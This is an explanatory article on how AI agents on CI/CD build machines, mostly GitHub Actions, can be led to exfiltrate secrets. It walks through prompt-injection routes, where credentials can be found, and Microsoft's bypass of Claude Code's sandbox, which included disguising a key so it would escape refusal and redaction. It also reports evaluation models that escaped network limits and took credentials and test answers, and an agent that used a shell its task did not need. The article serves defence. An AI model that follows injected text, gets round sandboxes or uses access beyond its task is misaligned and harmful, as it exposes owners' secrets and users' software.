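# Data exfiltration from build machines by AI agents with credentials and network access

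## Build machines, their secrets and the agents that run on them

A build machine is a computer that compiles, tests or releases software automatically. To do this, it holds secrets (passwords, keys and other data whose disclosure gives access or does harm) and sometimes private source code. Software teams now also run AI agents on these machines. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), file access or a web client. Exfiltration means moving a secret from where it belongs to a place where an unauthorised party can read it, for instance by pasting a password into a public comment. An agent with credentials and network access can do this, and a stranger may be able to prompt it to do so just by filing a bug report.

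### From pull request to published package

Continuous integration is the practice of merging small code changes often and testing each one automatically. Continuous delivery extends the automation to the release. The two are usually shortened to CI/CD, which *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes as systems that automate the build, test and deployment stages of software work. The running example here is GitHub Actions, the CI/CD service of the code-hosting site GitHub, because most of the research on agents concerns it. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026), which covers 8,031 pull requests by agents, GitHub Actions accounted for 96.77% of the CI/CD configuration changes.

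Suppose a volunteer wants to fix a bug in an open-source library. The volunteer copies the repository (the project's files with their full history), fixes the bug in the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal that the project's maintainers adopt the change. GitHub treats the opening of a pull request as an event and starts any workflows in the repository that are set to run on it. A workflow is a file that specifies which jobs a build machine runs, which events start them and what permissions they have.

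GitHub's documentation defines a job as a set of steps that run on the same machine, called a "runner". Each step is either a shell script or an action, a reusable package of automation that someone outside the project may have written. The date library's test job might fetch the code, install a compiler, download the libraries the project depends on and run the tests. These steps run in order and share one disk, so a later step can read whatever an earlier step leaves behind. Each job gets its own machine, and jobs run in parallel unless the workflow makes one wait for another.

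The tests pass, and a maintainer reads the change and merges it. Some days later the maintainer marks a new release, another event, which starts a different workflow. Several jobs build the library for different operating systems, then a packaging job bundles the results and uploads them to a package registry, the public catalogue from which other programmers' machines download libraries. Nobody handles the package by hand in this workflow. Anyone who controls the packaging job, or has its password, can publish under the library's name to everyone who installs it.

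Real projects run much more than this. Shah and colleagues studied 3,067 agent-written pull requests, which set off 61,837 workflow runs, or about twenty each.

### Why the machine has credentials and an open network

Several of those steps require a credential. GitHub gives private code only to authenticated callers, so it issues each job a token, a string that grants its permissions to anyone who presents it. This token, named GITHUB_TOKEN, can fetch code and, if the workflow grants permission, post comments or change files. Uploading to a registry usually requires a second credential, and deploying to a cloud provider usually requires a third. A registry token copied from a log works from a thief's laptop as well as from the build machine.

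An agent needs one more credential, so that the company running the model can bill for its use. The trend is towards storing fewer of these keys. For example, GitHub now lets the command-line version of its agent, Copilot, run in Actions on the built-in token, so nobody has to create and store a personal token.

Not every job receives all of this. GitHub withholds stored secrets from ordinary workflows that an outsider's pull request triggers, though maintainers can choose a trigger that supplies them. In its March security roadmap for Actions, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that it scoped secrets to a whole repository or organisation, and announced narrower scopes that would tie a secret to a particular branch or workflow.

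Providers have tended to leave outbound network access open and let customers restrict it, because a list of allowed addresses is hard to maintain. The date library's test job has to reach GitHub, the compiler's download site, a package registry and whatever servers the dependencies contact while they install. The release job adds more addresses, and an agent adds its model provider. The list changes whenever a dependency does, and one missing address breaks the build. GitHub's hosted machines allowed "unrestricted outbound network access" at the time of the March roadmap, which also announced a firewall. The exception is a short blocklist, which redirects requests for various cryptocurrency-mining pools and known malicious sites. Depot, which also rents out build machines, allows outbound connections to any external service by default, according to its guide *Use egress filters for GitHub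 Actions runners*.

This arrangement was risky before agents were added. GitHub's roadmap cites a year of attacks on build automation, including attacks on the projects tj-actions/changed-files, Nx and trivy-action. It says that in such attacks, untrusted code runs, finds credentials with more permissions than necessary, and sends them out over an unrestricted network connection.

### Hosted, self-hosted and personal machines

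A hosted machine belongs to the CI/CD provider. GitHub creates a new virtual machine (a simulated computer on shared hardware) for each job, except for its smallest, single-processor machines, which run as containers on a shared virtual machine. According to GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*, a process on the Linux and macOS machines can take administrator rights without a password. This makes it easier to install tools, but it also helps an intruder. Because the machine is short-lived, a malicious program cannot stay on the disk and wait for the next job. The short lifetime does little to prevent exfiltration, however, because a stolen token stays valid until it expires or somebody revokes it.

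Self-hosted machines belong to the organisation that uses them. Teams choose them when they need an unusual operating system or special hardware, and often because the machine has to reach internal systems. A self-hosted machine may run for months inside the company's network with files from earlier jobs still on it, but its owner sets the network rules. GitHub (2025) publishes a machine-readable list of the domains that a self-hosted runner must be able to contact, which an owner can use to start an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations, with all others blocked). GitHub's larger hosted machines can also join a customer's private network, so the two kinds overlap somewhat.

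A developer's own computer is in some respects a richer target than a build machine, because it may hold personal keys, logged-in browser sessions and the code of unrelated projects. But the developer is usually present, and the agent can ask before it runs a command. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast for attacks through project instruction files. Earlier demonstrations took place in a code editor with the developer present, and relied on an instruction file the project had already adopted. On a build machine, the agent runs unattended, and the file can arrive in the same pull request the agent is reviewing.

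### What agents do on these machines

A harness is the software between the model and the machine. It builds the model's prompt, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. If the model outputs a request to run the test suite, for example, the harness starts the command and returns the output to the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each package a harness as a ready-made action (Claude Code Action, Codex Action and Gemini CLI Action) that a maintainer can add to a workflow in a few lines.

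GitHub actions catalogued as "AI" often contain no agent. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,033 supposedly AI-assisted actions and classed only 160 as agentic, meaning the model could take steps such as editing files, running commands or posting comments. Another 572 used a language model without such powers, typically to return text, and 301 used no language model at all.

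Most agents on build machines read and comment more than they write. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) used automatic classification to infer the task of each current agent workflow in its sample. It found that 38.4% were for code review, 34.4% were for triage (sorting and labelling incoming reports), and only 5.7% were for implementing changes. The gap is wide, though the researchers call the classification exploratory.

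When agents do write code, several may work in sequence. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay et al., 2026) describes three agent workflows in dotnet/runtime, the repository of Microsoft's .NET platform. Every twelve hours, one agent investigates failed tests and files an issue for what it finds. A second reads those issues and attempts repairs. It opens a draft pull request or, when it cannot establish a fix, asks the people responsible for that code. A third runs daily, compares the other two agents' output with the maintainers' feedback, and proposes edits to the agents' written instructions. In one case, maintainers rejected an attempt to change a platform-specific cryptography test, and the third agent proposed a rule that such cases go to the specialists. The rule was adopted after human review. The agents communicate through issues, pull requests and run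 records, and never call one another directly.

These workflows use GitHub Agentic Workflows. The maintainer describes the job in ordinary prose below a block of settings, and a compiler turns the file into a standard workflow. GitHub released the system in public preview in June 2026 and advertises it for triaging issues, analyzing failed builds and updating documentation.

### How common they are

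Isbarov and colleagues report that a search of GitHub's code in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, 2,200 for Codex Action and 1,600 for Gemini CLI Action. A newer count by Ogenrwot and colleagues, from early October, looks much smaller. They examined 196,938 repositories with at least 300 commits (saved changes) and recent activity. Of these, 6,345 had contained an agent workflow at some time, and 4,598 (about 2.3%) still did, with 9,265 such workflows among them.

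The difference probably comes mostly from which repositories each team included. Two teams' counts of GitHub Agentic Workflows offer a rough check. Khelifi and colleagues used code search with no minimum repository size and found the workflows in 1,528 repositories, whereas Ogenrwot and colleagues found 377 projects currently using them among the larger, active projects they studied. Small and experimental repositories evidently make up much of the raw total. The 2.3% figure is therefore better for established projects, while the code-search counts better show how many such files exist in total.

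A security team that audits its repositories by searching for the vendors' three well-known action names would overlook a good part of its agent workflows, and this method also misses more each quarter. Dedicated actions made up 73.9% of newly detected agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025 and 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period, direct calls to an agent's command-line program rose from 7.3% to 27.6%, and GitHub Agentic Workflows rose from 0.4% to 26.6%.

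All of these are counts of files, so they do not show how often an agent ran. Some of the files in the October count only prepare a machine for Copilot. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 44% of repositories that adopt agent workflows drop them within a year. Adoption is higher among newer repositories, with 7.9% of those under a year old having had an agent workflow at some point, compared with 2.6% of older ones.

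Agents that run elsewhere also add to the load on build machines. More than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026 were first drafted by agents, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub put the September number at 110 million. Many of those agents presumably run on a developer's computer or a vendor's servers, but their pull requests can still trigger workflows, which at many projects run the submitted code. Total use of GitHub Actions has grown accordingly. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, put it at 500 million minutes a week for 2023, 1 billion for 2025, and 2.1 billion for an unfinished week in April 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

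### What changes when an agent replaces a script

Labelling new issues is one of the most harmless jobs a build machine does. A fixed script might look for the word "crash" in an issue and attach the label "bug". Anyone reading the script can see every command it contains, and unusual text in an issue will at worst lead to the wrong label.

Wang and colleagues take their main example from an agent that labelled issues in OpenAI's repository for Codex, its coding agent. In their simplified version, the workflow pasted the title and body of each new issue into the prompt, alongside the maintainers' request to choose suitable labels. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow. An ordinary script in a second job then applied the labels from the agent's answer. An outsider's text could therefore cause actions through the agent's own tools or through its answer, which the script used without checking.

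Prompt injection is text placed in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as instructions. For example, a pull request description might tell the reviewing agent to approve the change. Scripts are vulnerable to a similar attack. If a workflow pastes an issue title straight into a shell command, a title with the right punctuation becomes part of the command. That attack needs exact syntax, and a maintainer can prevent it by passing the title as data. With an agent, the attacker only needs to be persuasive, and there is no equivalent of correct quoting, because the agent has to read and interpret the text to do its job. Prompt injection does not always work, and some models resist it much better than others.

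The maintainers' part of the prompt has also become harder to check. The instruction files that Khelifi and colleagues examined had a median length of 556.5 words. A reviewer can trace what a twenty-line script will do with a strange input, but nobody can trace what a language model will do with one when its instructions are five hundred words of English. In a sample of 294 files, only 9.4% explicitly addressed defence against prompt injection, though that figure covers only the prose, and the settings or the platform may provide protection that the prose doesn't mention.

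The labelling agent is a risk mainly because it can do more than attach labels. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for the credentials, network connection and operating-system privileges that an agent inherits from the machine it runs on. The paper models an agent as a tuple (M, T, E, P) of model, tools, execution environment and available authority. The risk it identifies arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and is available to the agent's tools. The labelling agent needs only permission to read and label one issue. On a standard hosted machine, an agent with a shell also has administrator rights and can reach any address on the internet, unless the harness or the workflow removes this access. A secret can then be stolen without any software malfunctioning, if the agent accepts an outsider's text as an instruction, reads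 the secret and sends it over the open connection.

A manipulated agent has intact software but follows an outsider's instructions. An agent is compromised if its own program, tools or machine runs an attacker's code, for example because the build installed a malicious library. A harness that blocks a command also blocks it for a manipulated agent, but an attacker's code already running on the machine does not have to go through the harness.

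## Three conditions that together permit theft

An outsider can steal a secret through an agent if three conditions hold during the same run: the outsider can influence what the agent does, the agent can obtain the secret, and the agent can put information where the outsider can read it. An agent that labels issues on a public repository may well meet all three, because anyone can write an issue, the model's API key is on the machine, and the agent can post comments.

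The three conditions make theft possible but don't guarantee it. The model may ignore the outsider's text, or follow it and fail to find the secret. If any one condition is missing, however, the outsider cannot steal the secret this way, however persuasive the text is. That second point is more useful to a maintainer, who can't predict what a model will do with every issue but can check which secrets the agent can reach and where its output goes.

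Microsoft's threat researchers met all three conditions in a laboratory copy of a Claude Code Action workflow and reported the result to Anthropic in April 2026. They injected text that stood in for an outsider's issue or comment. The harness removed secrets from the environment where shell commands ran but did not isolate the agent's file-reading tool in the same way, and the agent used that tool to obtain the model key. Depending on the workflow's settings, the key could then have left in a web request, an issue comment or the job's log. Anthropic fixed the flaw within a week.

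With a compromised agent, the attacker meets the first condition without having to persuade a model.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The argument's best-known name, the "lethal trifecta", comes from the programmer Simon Willison. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists the three conditions as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. The combination is dangerous because the model receives the operator's instructions and the outsider's text as one continuous sequence and cannot reliably distinguish who wrote which part.

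A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read issues filed by strangers, read private repositories and open pull requests. An attacker could therefore file an issue that led an agent to publish private code. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the product flaws of this kind he had collected, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Those fixes don't help people who combine tools themselves, since no vendor controls the combination. Someone who adds an agent, a shell and a registry token to one workflow job is in much the same position.

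Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of these things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and "change state or communicate externally". Changing state means altering something beyond the conversation, such as a file, a setting or a published release. If a task needs all three, the rule is that the agent must not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check must approve what it does.

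The two lists differ mainly in that Meta's includes the words "change state". An agent that cannot send anything out falls outside Willison's trifecta, but it still breaks Meta's rule if a stranger's message could lead it to damage a production system. Meta also counts access to sensitive systems alongside access to private data, so permission to operate a system matters even if the system reveals nothing. Every agent with the full trifecta therefore breaks the Rule of Two, as do some agents without it.

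| What the agent can do | Has the lethal trifecta | Breaks the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Read strangers' issues, obtain a key and post public comments | Yes | Yes |
| Read strangers' issues and delete a production database, but send nothing out | No | Yes |
| Read strangers' issues and propose edits to a public website, with no access to secrets or sensitive systems | No | No |
| Read only text by trusted staff, use a release key and publish packages | No | No |

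Willison (2025) welcomed the broader property in *New prompt injection papers*, conceding that the trifecta covers only exfiltration and leaves out other, sometimes worse, results of prompt injection. He soon updated the piece with an objection to Meta's diagram, which had marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as "safe". He pointed out that this pair can do harm even without private data. For example, a stranger could get the website agent in the table to propose a malicious edit. The objection seems right, though it does not affect the argument about theft, since that agent has no secret to give away. Meta's page describes the rule as a supplement to ordinary security practice and says that satisfying it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

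Meta allows an agent to change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. If it instead read the internal systems first and browsed afterwards, it would still have the private data in its context (the text the model is working from) when it reached a hostile page.

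### Objections to the premises

Models that are better at refusing injected instructions reduce the risk of theft but don't eliminate it, because an outsider on a public repository can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Willison criticises products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. With fifty attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 92% if *p* is 5%, and about 5% if *p* is 0.1%.

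Real attempts are not independent. An attacker can learn from failures, and in tests that Willison reviews, attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. But a maintainer may notice a run of strange issues and block the account. Resistance can make theft much rarer, and a team with little to lose might reasonably settle for that, but it makes the premise false only if *p* reaches zero. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, doubts that any fix will reduce *p* to zero. The official advises reducing both the risk and the impact, and says that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

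A team can also try to keep outsiders' text away from the agent. Meta describes a hypothetical internal coding agent that must access and change production systems. Because the agent needs those abilities, Meta would filter everything it reads according to who wrote it, and have people review material that the filter wrongly blocks. This could work inside a company, but not for an agent that triages bug reports from the public, because that agent has to read strangers' text.

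Some tasks require a credential, but the agent does not have to hold it. For example, publishing a package requires a publishing token. A separate job can do the upload, or a credential proxy (a separate process that adds a credential to approved requests) can attach the token after the agent has made its request. This does not work when the secret is the material the agent works on. An agent that reviews private source code has to read the code, so the team must remove one of the other conditions instead. The team could accept only text written by colleagues, or send the review only to places that colleagues alone can read.

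The communication condition covers any outbound channel, meaning any route by which information from the machine becomes readable outside it, including comments, commits and logs. Disconnecting the machine from the internet may not be enough, because an outsider can still read the agent's answer if a later job posts it as a comment on a public issue. Willison calls the possibilities almost limitless and includes links that a person has to click. For Meta's example of an email assistant, the remedy is to restrict messages to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. That check depends on the person's attention, and Meta notes that a compliant design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

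### Misusing a key that stays where it is

A release agent can be set up so that it never sees its publishing token. When a package is ready, the agent asks a proxy to upload it. The proxy checks that the request is for the right registry and library, adds the token and sends the package on. If a stranger uses a pull request to persuade the agent to upload a version with a backdoor, the proxy will still approve it, because the registry and library are correct. The token stays secret, but the stranger has published malicious code under the library's name, which is what most thieves would have wanted the token for.

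Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Someone who lacks the program's authority directs it and tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, which users did not. According to UT Austin's lecture notes *Confused Deputy*, if a user names the billing file as the output file, the operating system confirms that the compiler may write there and lets it overwrite the billing records.

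The compiler had two sources of authority, the user and the administrator, and the system's check did not distinguish between them. One fix is for the user to open the file first and pass it to the compiler, so that the user's own permission comes with the request. This is harder with an agent, because it chooses its actions from text that mixes both parties' wishes. The NCSC recommends thinking of prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

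A partial substitute is to give the agent only the permissions of whoever is asking. Goel considers a company assistant that can read all the company's code, so an employee without access to a repository can ask the assistant to fetch its contents. Goel's remedy is a token limited to that employee's permissions. This works well when the assistant acts for known colleagues but poorly for public triage, because a stranger who files an issue usually isn't allowed to label it, so the agent couldn't label it either.

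Keeping the token behind a proxy still helps because an attacker who can misuse it only through the agent, unlike a thief with a copy, is limited to requests the proxy accepts and loses access when the run ends. After a theft, the owner has to revoke the token, but in the release example the urgent task is to withdraw the bad package, and a new token would not prevent a repeat.

However, misuse can lead to theft. If the proxy also fetches files from private repositories, a manipulated agent can request those files and paste them into a public comment. The private code is then stolen even though the token never moved. A list of the secrets an agent can obtain should therefore include whatever its permitted requests can return, as well as the credentials on the machine.

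### Accidents and sabotage

A secret can also leak when nobody is trying to take it. In Goel's example, an agent starts a build tool that fails and prints an error log containing keys. If the log is public, the result may be as bad as theft, because anyone who finds the keys can use them. Keeping the keys away from the tool would prevent this, and removing them from the log before publication might too. Screening outsiders' text would not help, since none is involved.

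The journalist Stevie Bonifield reported that an internal agent at Meta gave an employee inaccurate technical advice, which accidentally led to Meta employees having unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said that nobody mishandled user data. The agent did not need an outbound channel of its own, because its advice led to a change in who could see the data.

Sabotage requires outside influence and the ability to change something, but not access to a secret. Microsoft found an attempt at sabotage in a copy of an open-source documentation project. The workflow let an agent search the repository, read its files and open pull requests in response to any new issue. Someone filed an issue that looked like an ordinary feature request, and the agent added hidden malicious code to a documentation page and proposed the change. If the project had merged and published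 it, the page would have stolen login sessions from visitors' browsers. No secret would have left the build machine, so a control that checked only for outgoing secrets would have missed the attack.

### An agent that nobody attacked

An agent sometimes uses access its task does not require, even when no outsider prompts it to. Goel tested a small version of this with an agent built on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. The task required only reading and writing files, but the agent also had a shell and used it in four of ten runs. This was harmless in itself, but it suggests that an owner cannot assume an agent will not use permissions it doesn't need.

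Three AI companies disclosed far more serious cases in July and August 2026, all from tests of their models' hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape a restricted network, then used stolen credentials and other means to take test answers from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that broke into three organisations' systems and took credentials, after a misunderstanding with a contractor left internet access open. Meta then confirmed a similar break-in, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes to a configuration error. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

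None of these accounts involves an outside attacker. The models had been told to break into simulated systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the tests. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent on a build machine would do anything similar, but they do show that an agent can take real secrets without anyone intending to steal them. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model sent a real company's credentials to a collection point it had set up, apparently believing that the company was part of the exercise. Vetting every issue and pull request would not stop such an agent. Limits on its credentials and outbound channels would still restrict it, although OpenAI's models got past a network restriction that allowed only package installation.

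## Which secrets an agent can reach

An agent can usually obtain more secrets than its maintainer meant to give it. Suppose an agent corrects spelling in a project's documentation. The maintainer gave it only a model key and permission to open pull requests. But an earlier step in the same job logged in to a package registry, and the agent's shell can read the file where that login stored its credentials.

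### Ambient authority and inherited environments

The registry login is part of the ambient authority that the agent inherits from its machine. A program with ambient authority only has to name a resource and an operation. The system then decides whether to allow the operation based on a general property of the program, usually the user account it runs under. The system does not consider whether the program's task requires the resource.

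Miller, Yee and Shapiro explain why ordinary systems work this way in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). Running programs start and stop too quickly for anyone to keep a current list of which ones may use a file. Administrators therefore list accounts, which change rarely, and every program under an account gets all of that account's rights. The alternative is a capability system, in which each running program holds its own references to resources, and a reference both identifies a resource and grants access to it. A spelling agent in such a system would have no reference to the registry login, so it could not request it. Sandboxes and containers can now limit which parts of a machine a single process can reach, but the steps of a build job ordinarily share one account.

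Secrets also spread from program to program through the environment, a list of named text values that every process carries. When one process starts another, the new process gets a copy of the list unless the first supplies a different one. Maintainers put secrets in environment variables because almost every tool can read settings from them and because this keeps the secrets out of the repository's files. A registry token set for a test step goes to the shell that runs the step, then to the test program, then to any helper that a dependency starts. If the maintainer sets the variable for the whole job instead of one step, every step gets it, including the agent's.

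A harness can remove a secret from a command's environment before starting the command, but the harness's own process still has a copy. On Linux, a process can normally read the starting environment of another process under the same account, through special files that the operating system provides. Isbarov and colleagues used this method to recover a Gemini key from Google's harness, which had removed the key from the environment of the commands it started but not from its own.

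### Microsoft's finding in Claude Code

The flaw Microsoft described in June 2026, in the laboratory workflow mentioned earlier, involved a better-protected shell. Anthropic had anticipated that an outsider might manipulate the agent into looking for secrets, so its harness, Claude Code, could run shell commands inside Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox, with the credentials removed from the environment. Claude Code removed them automatically in workflows that people without write access to the repository could trigger. Microsoft's researchers let such people trigger their test workflow so that the protection would be active.

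The file-reading tool, by contrast, ran inside the harness's main process rather than a separate one, so the sandbox did not cover it. The main process still had the full environment, including the model key. When the injected text directed the agent to the special file that lists a process's own environment, the tool returned the key. It would also have exposed any other credential in that environment.

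The researchers had the agent alter the key so that it no longer looked like a credential. Otherwise, the model might have refused to repeat it, or GitHub's scanner might have redacted it. The researchers reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in version 2.1.128, which blocks the file-reading tool from opening some of these special files regardless of its other permissions.

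Microsoft's team first gained a foothold on the build machine and had a frontier model probe it for an hour, which produced nothing useful. They found the flaw only after they gave the model the action's source code and the obfuscated code of the underlying software kit, and directed its analysis themselves. A team that relied on a quick automated test could reasonably have concluded that the sandbox worked.

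The sandbox did isolate the shell, but isolation has to cover every tool, because a manipulated agent can use whichever one is least protected. A reviewer should therefore check each tool in the harness, including search tools, web clients and connectors to outside services, to find out which process does the work, what that process has in its environment, and which files it can open. According to Microsoft, Anthropic's fix is a list of forbidden files. This closes the route the researchers found but leaves the tool outside the sandbox, so a credential in some other readable file would need its own protection.

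### What other steps leave on the disk

Almost every job starts by fetching the project's code, usually with GitHub's checkout action. According to GitHub's *Action for checking out a repo*, the action saves the job's repository token in the local git settings so that later scripts can fetch and push code without logging in. A cleanup step deletes the token after the job, but an agent that runs between checkout and cleanup can read it.

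In the version of the checkout action that Isbarov and colleagues describe, the token was stored in the repository's git configuration file in base64, which anyone can decode. They discovered the exposure only by running real workflows, because the simulated machines in existing benchmarks contain no such file. Since version 6, the action has kept the token in a separate file in the machine's temporary directory. This should help prevent a job from accidentally including the token when it saves its whole working folder for download, but it does little against an agent that can search the disk. In one of the successful attacks by Isbarov and colleagues, the agent looked for the token in that temporary directory.

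Maintainers can turn off token saving with the persist-credentials setting, and most jobs that only read or test code don't need the saved token. If the harness has also received the token so that it can post comments, that copy stays on the machine.

The home directory is another common place to find credentials. Registry clients, container tools and cloud command-line programs tend to save logins there for later commands to use. SSH keys, which let a program log in to other machines or push code, are usually there too. On a fresh hosted machine, these files come from earlier steps in the same job. On a self-hosted machine, they may come from another team's job or from an administrator who configured the machine by hand a year earlier, and the person who adds an agent to a workflow may not know they exist.

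### Memory, and services that issue credentials on request

GitHub's runner program, which carries out the job, has to hold the job's secrets in memory to pass them to the steps that use them and to mask them in the log. A step that received no secret may therefore be able to get one by reading the runner's memory. This normally requires administrator rights, which hosted Linux machines grant without a password.

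*Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) describes malware that a group called TeamPCP spread in March 2026 through altered versions of trivy-action, which runs a security scanner in build jobs. The malware read the runner's memory for secrets that GitHub masks in logs, and searched the disk for cloud keys and SSH credentials. Researchers later estimated that the campaign exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials. The attack did not require an AI agent, but an agent with an unrestricted shell has access to the same memory and files.

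Some credentials do not exist on the machine until a program requests them. Cloud providers run a metadata service at an internal address that virtual machines can contact. If an owner attaches a role (a named set of permissions) to a machine, programs on that machine can get temporary credentials for the role from the service. Providers built this so that customers need not store permanent keys on disk. The service generally identifies only the machine, so an agent's shell can make the same request as the deployment script. GitHub's hosted machines do not carry a customer's role, but a self-hosted machine in the company's own cloud account often does, and the role may be broad because several kinds of job share the machine.

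Identity-token endpoints serve a similar purpose for individual jobs. If the workflow grants permission, the job receives an address and a request credential in its environment. A program can use them to obtain a signed statement of which repository and workflow it is running in. A cloud provider or package registry that trusts GitHub's signature will exchange the statement for a temporary credential, so the maintainer no longer has a long-lived key to protect. But an agent running in a job with this permission can request the statement and make the exchange too, so it may be able to obtain credentials even when no secrets are stored.

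### Caches, logs and saved files

A cache stores downloaded libraries and partly built files between runs, so that the next job finishes sooner. Sometimes a job accidentally caches a folder that contains a login. More seriously, a cache can give an outsider access to secrets in a different workflow. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, recounts that the security researcher Adnan Khan demonstrated this in 2024, starting from a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets. Code in that workflow could save a tampered file to the cache, and the release workflow would later restore the file and run it with the publishing credentials available.

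In December 2024, attackers used a poisoned cache against Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision library. The project's release workflow restored the cache and built two releases that contained a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers uploaded two more releases with a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

GitHub used to let workflows write to the cache regardless of which event started them. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), workflows started by untrusted events now get read-only access to the cache that trusted workflows restore from. A maintainer can override this, so a team that audits its agents should check whether anyone has.

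Logs contain secrets mostly because tools print them, as in Goel's example of the failed build. A maintainer may also print the environment on purpose while debugging. GitHub masks known secrets, but as Houwing notes, GitHub's security researchers warned in 2021 that masking offers little protection, because code in the workflow can read a secret and print it in another form. Files that a job saves for download can also expose secrets. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found tokens in such files from projects owned by Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division.

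An agent can also get secrets from logs. An agent that investigates failed builds has to read the logs of earlier jobs, including jobs that ran with credentials it never received. If masking missed a key in one of those logs, the agent reads the key into its context during its normal work.

### What the holder of each credential can do

The harm from a stolen credential depends on what it permits and how long it stays valid. The lifetimes below are typical, and all except the repository token's vary with the issuer and the owner's settings.

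| Credential | What the holder can do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Read one repository and, if the workflow allows it, change files, post comments or create releases | Until the job ends, with a maximum of 6 hours on hosted machines and 24 on self-hosted ones |
| Model API key | Use the model at the owner's expense, and sometimes read files stored in the same account | Until the owner revokes it, unless it has an expiry date |
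| Package-publishing token | Publish new versions of the packages it covers | Months or until revocation if stored as a secret; minutes if the registry issues it to a verified job |
| Cloud role | Whatever the role permits, such as reading stored data or replacing a running service | Often about an hour, though a program on the machine can request fresh credentials |
| Signing key | Sign software so that it appears to come from the owner | Often years, until the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it |

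GitHub issues a new repository token before each job, and the token works only while that job is running. If the token leaks in a comment, a thief has to use it before the job ends, so a short time limit on agent jobs reduces the risk somewhat. A model key posted in the same comment would still work after the job ends.

A short-lived credential can still cause considerable damage. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes an attack in April 2026 on elementary-data, a package on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. One of the project's workflows inserted comment text directly into a shell script, so a single crafted comment ran as code with a repository token that had write access. The attacker used the token to commit a malicious file and mark a new release, which the project's own release workflow then published.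 The token did not allow uploads to PyPI, but it let the attacker change what the release workflow uploaded. A team assessing a token should therefore consider which other workflows its holder can influence.

Older repositories may grant this kind of write access by default. Houwing writes that GitHub made the default token read-only in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. Owners of existing ones had to opt in.

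### When outsiders' contributions run with secrets

Someone without write access to a repository usually contributes through a fork, a separate copy of it. Whether a pull request from a fork gets secrets depends mainly on which of two similarly named events starts the workflow.

Under the pull_request event, GitHub runs the workflow file as it would look after the proposed change. A contributor could therefore edit the workflow to print every secret it receives, so GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks. GitHub (2021) described the rule for public repositories as a read-only token and no access to secrets, and it still applies. Private repositories have separate settings that let owners send secrets to workflows triggered by pull requests from forks. A pull request from a branch inside the repository can also receive secrets, since its author already has write access.

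These limits prevented workflows from doing some simple chores, such as labeling a pull request, which requires more than a read-only token. GitHub added the pull_request_target event in 2020 to solve this. Under this event the workflow file comes from the project rather than the contributor, so GitHub supplies secrets and a token that can write. This is safe as long as the workflow never runs the contributor's code. But maintainers often fetch the fork's code and run its tests with the project's secrets present, typically because they want to test the contribution against a private registry. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". According to Trent, TeamPCP's campaign began with one in February 2026, when the group found such a workflow in the Trivy project and stole a service account's token.

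Agents make it harder to choose between pull_request and pull_request_target. A reviewing agent needs a model key, but if the key is a stored secret, a workflow triggered by pull_request won't receive it when the pull request comes from a fork. Isbarov and colleagues had to switch Google's example workflow to pull_request_target for this reason, and they call that event the natural choice for projects that want fully automated review of outside contributions. The repository token is available under both events, but under pull_request it is read-only for forks.

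GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* tells maintainers to ensure that the workflow only inspects a contributor's code as data and never executes it. This advice offers less protection when an agent, rather than a script, inspects the code, because the agent may follow instructions in the code and can then run its own commands with access to the workflow's secrets.

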